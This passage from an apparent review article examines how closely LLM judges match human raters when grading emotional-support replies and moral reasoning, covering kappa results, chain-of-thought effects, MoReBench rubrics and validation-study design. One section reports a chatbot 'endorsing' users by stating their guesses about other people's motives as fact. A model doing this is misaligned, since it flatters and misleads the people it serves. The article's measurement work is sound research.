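| EPITOME | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Perceived Empathy | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Lend an Ear | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
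| All 21 questions | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Across all three models and 21 questions, the average kappa was 0.49 with either prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reasoned under both prompts, so GPT-4o and Claude provide a better comparison of the two. Their combined average was 0.47 with either prompt.

Chain of thought had opposite effects in two frameworks. With it, GPT-4o and Claude improved in 15 of 18 comparisons on Perceived Empathy but got worse in all 12 on Lend an Ear. The effect differed even for similar questions. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.67 for practical advice in Perceived Empathy and fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for unsolicited advice in Lend an Ear.

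With reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude both improved by 0.11 at judging how understood the person would feel, but both got worse at judging encouragement to say more, which is easy to see in the text. These results don't fit the proposed explanation of the jam study, because if it applied to judges, reasoning should do most harm to judgements about qualities that are hard to put into words.

It is unclear what went wrong on Lend an Ear. Its conversations are the longest, with a median of 13 turns, so the models' reasoning may have focused on only a few turns. Alternatively, the prompt may have been the cause. The supplement prints only the few-shot version. If the chain-of-thought version left out the expert-scored examples, the omission may have hurt scoring most on Lend an Ear, because the researchers had only just devised its framework.

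Gemini's median kappa with the few-shot prompt is 0.60 in the main results but 0.53 in the supplement, an unexplained difference of 0.07 for what appears to be the same model and prompt. Chain of thought changed the three models' medians by −0.05, +0.07 and +0.05, so none of these changes is larger than that difference.

The earlier test by Chochlakis and colleagues on emotion labels also found that reasoning helped the best models very little. Both comparisons used models that are now more than a year old, and only one involved grading. Two comparisons are far too few to settle whether a current judge should reason before scoring a message to a grieving person.

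### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

People wrote all the replies in Kumar and colleagues' study, but LLM judges will more often grade replies from chatbots. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

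Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the replies for nine behaviours. A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, sorted these into three groups:

| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating the person's emotions, calming them, affirming their worth |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, pushing back on a moral judgement |
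| Endorse | Agreeing with the person's moral judgement, stating their assumptions as fact, raising the emotional intensity |

Endorse was nearly uncorrelated with the other two groups, so a reply can be very soothing whether or not it takes the user's side.

For each behaviour, the judge first decides whether it is present, then scores it 0 if absent or rates its severity from 1 to 4 if present. A group's score is the average of its three behaviour scores. Separating the two steps distinguishes a rater who missed a behaviour from one who noticed it but misjudged its severity. It also helps with rare behaviours, for which weighted kappa is unstable.

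One reply to the bereaved user says, "I'm so sorry about your dog. That was a hurtful thing for your boss to say." A judge might give it a 2 for agreeing with the user's moral judgement and 0 for the other two Endorse behaviours, for an Endorse score of 0.67. The original reply would score 0 on Endorse, but its line "Your boss probably means well" offers another interpretation and could earn a high score for Reframe. These scores describe what the replies do and don't measure which is better. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has treated the user unfairly.

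For several behaviours, the rubric describes a severity of 1 as a reply in which the behaviour is absent, although a judge should already have given such a reply a 0. Its example of a 1 on emotional validation is "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal", so a reply that invalidates the user's feelings scores higher than one that never mentions them.

The prompt tells the judges to write the evidence first and let the score follow from it, but the output format puts the score before the rationale for every behaviour. Both judges ran at low reasoning effort and may have reasoned before writing anything visible. The researchers didn't test them with reasoning off, so the results can't show whether reasoning helped.

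### How closely the judges matched trained raters

Two people from a university's professional counselling programme rated 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had produced them. The weighted kappas were:

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
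| Claude Sonnet 5 and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The two LLM judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay raters' average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The judges did well, and about equally well on all three groups. On Endorse, each judge agreed with the trained raters' average more than the trained raters agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show the judges outperformed people, because averaging removes some of each rater's noise. The 95% interval for the trained raters' agreement with each other on Endorse is also very wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

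The researchers chose the 60 replies to include many with high Endorse scores from Qwen and many with low ones. Spreading out the scores tends to raise kappa, so agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary sample of replies.

The two judges agreed with each other on Endorse at 0.75, far above the trained raters' 0.40. As with the Thai bar exam, the judges' higher agreement could reflect either more careful grading or shared blind spots. Without the trained raters' scores, it would have looked like proof that endorsement is easy to measure.

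The ratings suggest that the personas made a modest difference. Both the friend's and the therapist's replies were more soothing than the baseline replies, which had no persona. The friend endorsed more than the baseline (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reframed more.

### Why lay raters missed endorsement

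Chi and colleagues also asked 94 adults in the United States to rate replies from the same pool, with about three raters per reply. In 30 cases, both trained raters had identified an Endorse behaviour. Most of the lay raters who saw the reply also spotted it in 18 of those cases, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%).

The researchers' explanation is that endorsement usually sounds like support. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed users' views more often by calmly agreeing about someone's motives or fault than by expressing anger on the user's behalf, which it seldom did. The rubric's example of a strong endorsement of this kind is "They clearly don't respect you". A sympathetic reader could easily take this for kindness, but it treats a guess about another person as a fact.

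This is plausible, but the lay raters' results on the other groups suggest a further reason:

| Group | Spotted when present | Ruled out when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 1.31 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 1.28 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 1.33 |

Here d′ measures how well the raters separated present from absent behaviours, as it did for right and wrong answers in the study of multimodal judges. It is almost the same for all three groups. The lay raters seem to have been about as discerning on endorsement as on soothing, but much more reluctant to report endorsement. They may have needed stronger evidence before saying that a kind reply took sides.

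The numbers are small, and majority votes hide some of the difficulty. Individual lay raters agreed with one another much less on Endorse than on the other groups, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for Soothe and 0.27 for Reframe. (The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is another measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly.)

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found that lay people reliably judged responses more empathic when they followed accepted principles of empathic communication. But judging empathy is a different task from noticing that a warm reply also accepts a doubtful accusation.

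### Therapy transcripts

Raters' training may matter as much as their professional background. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, had GPT-4o-mini rate therapists' empathy in transcripts of real sessions. It used three of the questions from EPITOME and a fourth about reflection, which means restating or building on what the client has just said. Three students rated 50 of the therapists' utterances for each question:

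| Therapist behaviour | ICC among students | ICC between model and students | Pearson correlation of model and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating understanding | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Exploring the client's experience | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed less on communicating understanding than on any other EPITOME question. In this study, the students agreed well on it, and the model matched their ratings better than on anything else.

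Part of the difference comes from how agreement was measured. The students' ICCs are for the average of three raters, which is more reliable than a single rating. An ICC of 0.76 for the average corresponds to about 0.52 for a single student, which is still well above the experts' median of 0.29.

The texts differed, and therapists may express understanding more explicitly than strangers on Reddit. The students had also practised rating examples and discussed their disagreements in workshops, while the experts had only a brief overview. Low agreement on a question therefore doesn't prove that people can't rate it consistently. However, workshops can raise agreement by teaching everyone the same debatable convention. Chen and colleagues caution that the students were not clinicians, so these figures don't measure agreement with clinical judgement.

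The empathy prompts told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score, and to cite the conversation in that explanation. The researchers also averaged three runs. They say that making the model cite specific cues improved its consistency, but they offer this as a lesson from developing the prompts, not as the result of a controlled test.

GPT-4o-mini agreed less closely with the human raters on the clients' emotions. Its ICC with them averaged 0.61 over nine emotions and was below 0.5 for fear, anxiety and depression. When the researchers switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash for this task, the average rose to 0.74. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they had chosen Gemini as the best of six models on the same human ratings. Anger and disgust were among the easiest emotions for Gemini to recognise, and depression was the hardest.

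### Reading between the lines

Emotional support often depends on understanding what someone means but doesn't say. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested whether a judge could grade this kind of interpretation, though they used interviews with mathematics teachers, which were not especially emotional. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts, with instructions to convey what the speaker was trying to express rather than repeat the words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them.

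The judge's scores broadly followed the human ratings in comparisons between models, though the size of the scores differed a lot. On individual excerpts, its scores for faithfulness and correctness differed systematically from people's, particularly when an interpretation was nuanced or not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models but not to replace human raters.

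A possible cause is the definition of faithfulness, which requires a response to stay grounded in the context and avoid unsupported information. A good interpretation has to go beyond what the speaker said, so a strict judge could treat it as unsupported. The judge could do the same with a reply to the bereaved user such as "It sounds as if nobody at work understood what that dog meant to you." The user never said this, but they might feel perfectly understood.

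### Whose ratings count?

The human ratings in these studies came from communications professors, trainee or qualified counsellors, psychology students and members of the public. An LLM judge can agree well with one group and badly with another, so an evaluator has to decide whose judgement the scores should reproduce.

In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter in Lend an Ear wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it for validation, encouragement to say more, or understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

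However, the crowd agreed more closely than the experts did with the people who had asked for support. These support-seekers had rated how the replies made them feel on six of the Perceived Empathy questions. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support-seekers may simply have been generous, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. That could well be part of the explanation, as the support-seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7.

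Even so, the questions were about how understood or accepted a reply would make that person feel, and that person surely knows this best. Gemini's agreement with the experts on these questions was between 0.45 and 0.63. This shows that it can reproduce expert opinion about how a reply should make someone feel, but not that it can predict how the person actually felt.

Endorsement poses the opposite problem, because users may like a reply that doesn't benefit them. Chi and colleagues' lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0–4 scale), although the friend's contained more endorsement. But the two personas differed on Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so a large gap in helpfulness was unlikely anyway. The raters hadn't written the posts themselves, and the study didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

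To learn whether a reply would comfort a bereaved user, it is best to ask people who have received such replies. Trained raters are a better standard for checking whether a chatbot confirms a user's worst suspicions about their boss, since the user may be glad of the confirmation.

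## How well do LLM judges rate ethical content?

Suppose the bereaved user asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to call in sick for a day to grieve. The chatbot replies, "You've had a real loss, and you need some time. Ask your boss for a day of unpaid leave."

A judge could do three different things here: decide for itself whether calling in sick would be wrong, grade the quality of the chatbot's moral reasoning, or check the reply against a written policy, such as a rule against helping users deceive their employers.

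An LLM judge's verdict is easy to grade when almost everyone agrees about the case, such as a user's plan to get a day off by framing a colleague for theft. Thoughtful people disagree about whether it is acceptable to call in sick to grieve. An evaluator can only compare the judge's verdicts with people's opinions, even if there is a right answer in such cases, as some philosophers would say.

Some parts of moral reasoning can be right or wrong. If a tired user asks whether to call in sick, for example, the reply either mentions that this would be a lie or it doesn't. But good reasoners differ on how much the lie should count against the user's need for rest, so two replies with opposite conclusions can both deserve top marks.

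Policy checks have the clearest standard, because a score is correct if it applies the policy as its writers intended, even if the policy is bad. Moral words in the policy, such as "harmful", still cause disagreement, but the writers can settle it by defining them. Netflix's sensitivity questions were policy checks, and reasoning before scoring did not clearly help its proprietary judge on them. On RewardBench's safety pairs, a rubric helped a small judge more than thinking mode did.

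### Turning moral reasoning into yes-or-no questions

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for grading moral reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, and in others, an AI system has to act. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for judging responses. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, another revised them, and the research team reviewed the result. The 23,018 criteria have weights from +3 for something essential to −3 for a serious fault.

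In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for the sake of medical research after a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns +3 for clearly recommending one course or the other, but the rubric doesn't say which. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague counts as −3. (For dilemmas in which an AI system has to act, the instructions do let experts require a particular answer.)

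A rubric of this kind for the bereaved user might contain four criteria:

- +3: It recognises that the user needs time to grieve.
- +2: It recognises that calling in sick would deceive the boss.
- +2: It suggests an honest alternative.
- −3: It claims that only one choice could possibly be acceptable.

A response gets the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, and its score is the share of the total weight it gets, ignoring signs. The chatbot's reply meets the first and third criteria, misses the second and avoids the fourth, so it scores (3 + 2 + 3)/10, or 80 out of 100. This calculation follows the paper's description of the score rather than the printed formula, which, taken literally, would reward a response for meeting negative criteria.

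The LLM judge is given a response and one criterion, and is prompted to answer only yes or no. A program then adds up the weights to get the total. So the experts have made most of the moral judgements before the judge starts, and the judge mainly has to read carefully.

### How closely the judge agrees with experts

To validate the judge, Chiu and colleagues had three models respond to 100 dilemmas. Two experts independently marked every criterion, producing 7,176 pairs of marks, and the researchers randomly chose one expert's marks as the reference. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort matched the reference best, with a macro-F1 of 77.9. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 77.2 for about an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used it in the rest of the study.

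The other expert scored only 74.9 against the same reference, lower than 17 of the 20 judge settings they tried. This is hard to square with the paper's claim that the experts' agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.75. If two raters say yes equally often, the two measures have a simple relation:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa)/2

A kappa of 0.75 would therefore mean a macro-F1 of about 87.5, while a macro-F1 of 74.9 implies a kappa of about 0.50. Perhaps the paper reports the macro-F1 as a kappa by mistake.

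If the experts really agreed at about 0.50, their marks are a noisy reference. A judge that always gave the right answer would score about 85 against those marks, assuming that the experts' mistakes were independent and that half of the right answers were yes. So the best judges are about as good as a second expert at this task but could still improve.

The researchers validated the judge on polished responses of about 500 words, then used it mainly to grade models' thinking traces, which are often less tidy. The judge may be less accurate on these traces.

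They also checked whether the rubrics favour one conclusion over the other. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference.

This test can't show that the rubrics are neutral. If the Himalayan rubric favours turning back and another rubric favours taking a risk, those biases would tend to cancel out in the averages, because the researchers assigned the conclusions at random. A better test would compare the scores for opposing arguments within each dilemma, ideally with several arguments on each side.

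### Are the rubrics too demanding?

The thinking traces of 14 models averaged 55 out of 100 on MoReBench, which the researchers took as a sign that models reason poorly about moral dilemmas. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that a response can be good without mentioning everything on an expert's list. *Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly points out that the rubrics favour models that mention each criterion explicitly.

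Longer responses have more chances to do so, so Chiu and colleagues also report the score per 1,000 characters of average response length. This adjustment lowers GPT-5 from 61.3 to 15.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 only from 50.9 to 40.0, which reverses their order. Which score to use depends on how much brevity matters, and no judge can decide that.

Zhu and Lazar ran three tests. In the first, they gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. The MoReBench judge then checked whether each point in the expert's rubric also appeared in the model's. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

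| Model | Expert points covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Models evidently leave out many considerations that they could list if asked. But a model with 3 billion parameters does almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. A long list of general points may match most of what an expert wrote, particularly if the judge only has to find the same underlying idea. Scoring each model's rubric against the expert rubric for a different dilemma would show how much of the coverage comes from such general points.

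The second test counted points that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the experts'. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models had 5,748 such points and the experts had 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. Nearly half of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as the point that a response should connect its reasoning to its conclusion. Without that category, the ratio drops to about 1.6. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration.

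The third test concerns the wording of the criteria. When an expert and a model wrote criteria that made roughly the same point, the judge found that responses met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. Contrary to their instructions, the experts often combined two requirements in one criterion or added a condition. The Himalayan rubric has a different flaw, because one criterion requires the response to identify Alex as the strongest climber, but the dilemma only calls him the most reliable.

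GPT-5.4 then checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should apply to most good responses. It rewrote those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were surely too narrow. But more general criteria will raise scores even if the originals were fine, so we can't infer from the rise how many were faulty. The new rubrics also hardly separate the models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9, so an evaluator would learn very little about which gives better ethical advice.

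Zhu and Lazar add that, without a human comparison, nobody can say whether a score of 60 is below or above human level. MoReBench's 30 dilemmas with expert arguments allow a small comparison. If the experts' scores are on the same scale as the models', philosophers trying to write a high-quality 500-word argument scored about 54, roughly the same as the average thinking trace. The best model's traces averaged 70. This supports the objection that a middling score is weak evidence of poor moral reasoning. The gap between the best model and the philosophers also suggests that the score partly measures something other than quality, unless that model reasons much better than they do.

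The dispute shows that even if the MoReBench judge marked every criterion exactly as an expert would, the wording of the criteria could still make the total score misleading.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Moral verdicts raise a different problem. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared both the verdicts and the reasons of people and models. They picked 500 short items from an older dataset called ETHICS, 100 in each of five domains:

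- Commonsense morality: is this action wrong?
- Deontology: is this a reasonable excuse for not doing a duty?
- Justice: is this expectation reasonable?
- Utilitarianism: which of two outcomes is better overall?
- Virtue: does this person show a given trait?

Three of five annotators judged each item, and seven models answered the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. Claude's agreement ranged from 82% on justice to 94% on deontology. The smallest Gemma model matched the majority on 91% of commonsense items but only 50.5% of utilitarian ones, where random guessing would get 50%.

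The paper reports kappas of about 0.85 for the three strongest models and 0.755 for the human annotators, but these aren't comparable. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 22% for the models and about 51% for the humans. 22% is too low for questions with two possible answers, and may come from pooling the labels of all five domains. With the humans' chance rate, Claude's kappa would be about 0.77.

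In three of the domains, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping or respect. Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard score to measure overlap when several reasons could be chosen, and the share of matching choices when only one could.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
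| Deontology: principles (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Deontology: what is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice: reason for the verdict | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People also often gave different reasons from one another, so the low figures in the last column partly reflect disagreement among people. A person and a model overlapped almost as much as two people did on the principles behind the deontology verdicts.

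The better evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. People most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of the time), while the frontier models most often called it "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one item, someone asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, but all the models called it morally wrong. Deontology was also the domain where Claude's verdicts matched people's best.

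Models cited promise-keeping much less often than people did when judging excuses, and cited respect more often when judging everyday wrongdoing (25.7% for the frontier models, 18.4% for people). Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority verdict equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed considerably more from people's than Claude's did.

An LLM judge can match human verdicts while applying different standards, because most cases get the same verdict under either standard. Suppose one judge objects to falsely calling in sick because it is a lie, and another objects because colleagues have to cover the shift. When nobody has to cover, only the first judge objects. If 90% of the test cases involve both a lie and extra work for colleagues, and the rest involve only a lie, the two judges will agree 90% of the time. They would disagree far more often about remote workers who set their own hours,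 since colleagues rarely have to cover for them.

The output format put the verdict before the reason, so the models' reasons may be post-hoc rationalisations. The five annotators had broadly the same Central European background, and another group might have cited promises less and respect more.

### Noticing what matters

People who want ethical advice rarely point out which facts are morally important. The bereaved user might mention, between remarks about the weather and the rota, that a colleague has already cancelled her own leave this week. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models identify such facts.

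In the first experiment, six models and members of the public responded to 12 moral cases from earlier papers. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being told that some came from models. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse on any question.

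For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words, and mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, while the other three models did about as well. The models weren't significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

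The results are in log-odds, which makes the changes look larger than they are. Claude's estimate fell from +0.14 to −0.35, which means an assessor would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

The hidden features may not have caused this. The first set of cases may have been in the models' training data. Most of the first group of assessors lived in North America, while most of the second lived in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o had also rewritten the new cases, which may have helped it keep up. In both experiments, the researchers compared each model's first response with the best of several human ones, so the human standard was higher than a typical person's.

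The assessors may not have been good judges of moral reasoning either. They rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's on any question. Philosophers may be no better at these cases, or the assessors may have failed to recognise the better answers.

All six models are now old, and Kilov et al. tested them as reasoners, not as judges. But a judge that overlooks the colleague's cancelled leave can't mark a reply down for ignoring it. A rubric like MoReBench's avoids this by listing what the judge should look for. A judge told only to rate ethical advice from 1 to 10 has to find the relevant facts itself, so good results with detailed rubrics may not carry over.

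### Does it help to reason before scoring?

The validation of the MoReBench judge contains a direct test of this. The prompt always asked for a bare yes or no, but Chiu and colleagues ran several judges with thinking on and off, or at minimal and high effort. Their macro-F1 against the expert's marks was:

| Judge | Thinking off or minimal | Thinking on or high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.65 | 74.42 |
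| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.23 | 75.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.34 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.49 | 76.60 |
| GPT-5 | 76.01 | 77.85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.21 | 76.16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.54 | 75.43 |

More thinking helped all three GPT-5 judges, especially the smallest, and made Claude and Gemini worse. If the 7,176 marks were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about half a point. The marks come from only 100 dilemmas, so the real error is probably larger, and the changes for DeepSeek and Qwen3 could easily be noise.

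Turning thinking on raised the cost of running Claude from $37 to $170 and GPT-5 from $15 to $156, as expected when a judge writes a chain of thought before a one-word answer. The costs for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were almost the same in both settings, so either those costs are wrong or these judges did little extra thinking. The most trustworthy comparisons are therefore those for Claude, which got worse with thinking on, and the GPT-5 models, which got better.

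This experiment measures whether reasoning helps a judge apply a criterion that someone else wrote. It provides little evidence about a judge that gives ethical advice a single overall score, where reasoning could help more or hurt more.

Reasoning before scoring could help an LLM judge consider more of an ethical case. A judge that only gives a score might reward a chatbot's reply for its sympathy, even if the reply ignores a colleague affected by the decision. Listing everyone affected first might expose that omission. Zhu and Lazar's first test makes this plausible, because models listed many more considerations when writing a rubric than when simply responding.

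Reasoning before scoring could also do harm if the judge argues fluently for one moral framework and scores accordingly. A judge that starts from the duty not to lie might score the reply high because it steers the user towards honesty, while one that starts from the user's wellbeing might score it low because the boss may refuse the leave, and both rationales would sound convincing. Chochlakis and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's reasoning about moral labels was plausible even when it came from scrambled examples.

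Judges may also be better at reasoning within some ethical frameworks than others. In a separate set of 150 MoReBench dilemmas, models had to reason within a given theory. They averaged 65.9 on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 on a theory that bases morality on self-interested bargaining. These scores don't show that judges favor the frameworks they handle best, but a judge that did could underrate advice that appeals to character, such as asking what a loyal friend would do.

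The 30 dilemmas with expert arguments on both sides would be well suited to testing this. A judge could give each argument an overall score, several times with reasoning first and several times without. If reasoning makes the judge consider more of the case, the strong arguments on both sides should score further above the mediocre ones. If it makes the judge argue for one side, the gap between the two strong arguments should widen, and the side that scores higher might change from run to run.

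## How should an evaluator choose and test a protocol?

An evaluator choosing a protocol for a new rubric will probably start with the model developers' advice. Developers generally recommend reasoning before scoring, but their guides include no tests to support this advice.

### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends turning thinking on for the grader and claims that reasoning before the score improves evaluation, particularly when a task needs complex judgement. As recently as August 2026, Anthropic instead advised asking the grader to think first "and then discard the reasoning". The sample prompt used to request visible reasoning before the verdict, but now requests only the verdict. Anthropic cites no experiment for either approach.

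Anthropic's sample code never sets the thinking mode, so whether the grader thinks depends on the model's default. In one example, a model rates the empathy of a customer-service reply from 1 to 5, and the prompt ends with "Output only the number." Anyone who copies this code should check their model's default before describing the scores as reasoned or unreasoned.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* similarly states that "reasoning before scoring improves eval performance", but cites no test. It also claims that judges like GPT-4.1 agree with people over 80% of the time, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues wrote about GPT-4 in 2023.

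In OpenAI's *Graders*, however, the output format for a scoring model lists the result before the reasoning steps. OpenAI describes the steps as space to think through the score, but a model that fills in the fields in this order is a score-first judge. A reasoning model such as o3-mini would still think before writing either field, but GPT-4o, which the tool also supports, would not. OpenAI is phasing the tool out.

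Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* recommended chain-of-thought prompts in 2025. By September 2026, Google's series on judges no longer listed that page, though Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* still advised comparing a judge's scores with human ratings. The built-in prompts in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* request an explanation before the answer.

This advice fits the results on mathematics and code, but it doesn't distinguish those tasks from grading emotional support. Anthropic also never explained why the reasoning should be discarded. Leaving it out of the reported result is harmless, but an evaluator who deletes it can't check it for mistakes later.

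### Designing a validation study

Suppose an evaluator wants to grade replies to people like the bereaved user. The evaluator could test the protocols as follows:

1. Collect real replies, including good, bad and contested ones, and set some aside for drafting the prompts.
2. Have at least five qualified people rate each reply on each criterion, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's.
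3. Run the same judge score-only, score-first and reason-first, with an identical rubric. The prompts should differ only in what they tell the judge to write.
4. Repeat each condition several times with sampling on.
5. Record the model version, thinking mode, reasoning effort, temperature and token limit. If thinking can be switched on and off, run all three protocols both ways.

Without the score-first condition, an evaluator can't tell whether a benefit comes from the reasons or merely from asking for them. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, most of the benefit came from asking. The condition is easy to leave out because few people would want to use it.

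The evaluator should measure the judge's agreement with each human rater separately, average the results, and compare this average with the agreement between pairs of raters. Comparing the judge with the raters' average instead would make the judge look better than it is.

That average is itself noisy. If two raters' scores typically correlate at 0.4, a judge that perfectly predicted what all such raters would say on average could correlate at only about 0.82 with the average of three raters, or 0.88 with the average of five. (This assumes the raters' deviations are independent.)

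The evaluator should also report the results by criterion. An overall average would have hidden Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor performance on dismissed emotions.

### Matching the cost

A long rationale costs more than a bare score, so a fair comparison gives each protocol the same budget. Suppose the prompt has 800 tokens, a score takes 5, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Measuring cost in input tokens gives:

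| Condition | Output per run | Cost per run | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long rationale, then a score | 1,005 | 5,825 | 1 | 5,825 |
| Short rationales, then scores | 105 | 1,325 | 4 | 5,300 |
| Score-only | 5 | 825 | 7 | 5,775 |

The evaluator should compare the score from one run with a long rationale to the average score from four runs with short rationales or seven score-only runs. If the long rationale does better, that suggests the extra reasoning helps more than the extra runs. If thinking is on, the chain of thought also counts as output.

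The number of bare scores an evaluator can buy for the price of one short rationale depends heavily on how the provider charges for the prompt. If it charges only once for several outputs from the same prompt, the same budget buys nine short rationales or 201 bare scores. That is more scores than an evaluator needs for one reply, especially if the provider reveals the score probabilities. The evaluator could also send only the harder replies to a reasoning judge, at a cost that depends on how many there are.

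Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt reduces noise only if the judge samples its outputs, because at temperature 0 the runs should produce nearly identical scores. Xu and colleagues ran each item ten times both with the score levels in a fixed order and with the order varied, to separate the effect of removing position bias from the effect of averaging out noise. But their default temperature was 0. If they used that default here, the fixed-order condition gained almost nothing from averaging, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

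### How many items?

Suppose the criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply takes the boss's side, and the evaluator counts a verdict as correct if it matches the majority of raters. Both protocols judge the same items, and the items that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which protocol is more accurate. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong.

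Let d be the share of items on which exactly one protocol is correct, and let δ be the difference in accuracy. The approximate number of items needed is:

n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

For a 5% two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists, z₂ is 0.84.

If one protocol alone is correct on 12% of items and the other alone on 8%, then d = 0.20 and δ = 0.04:

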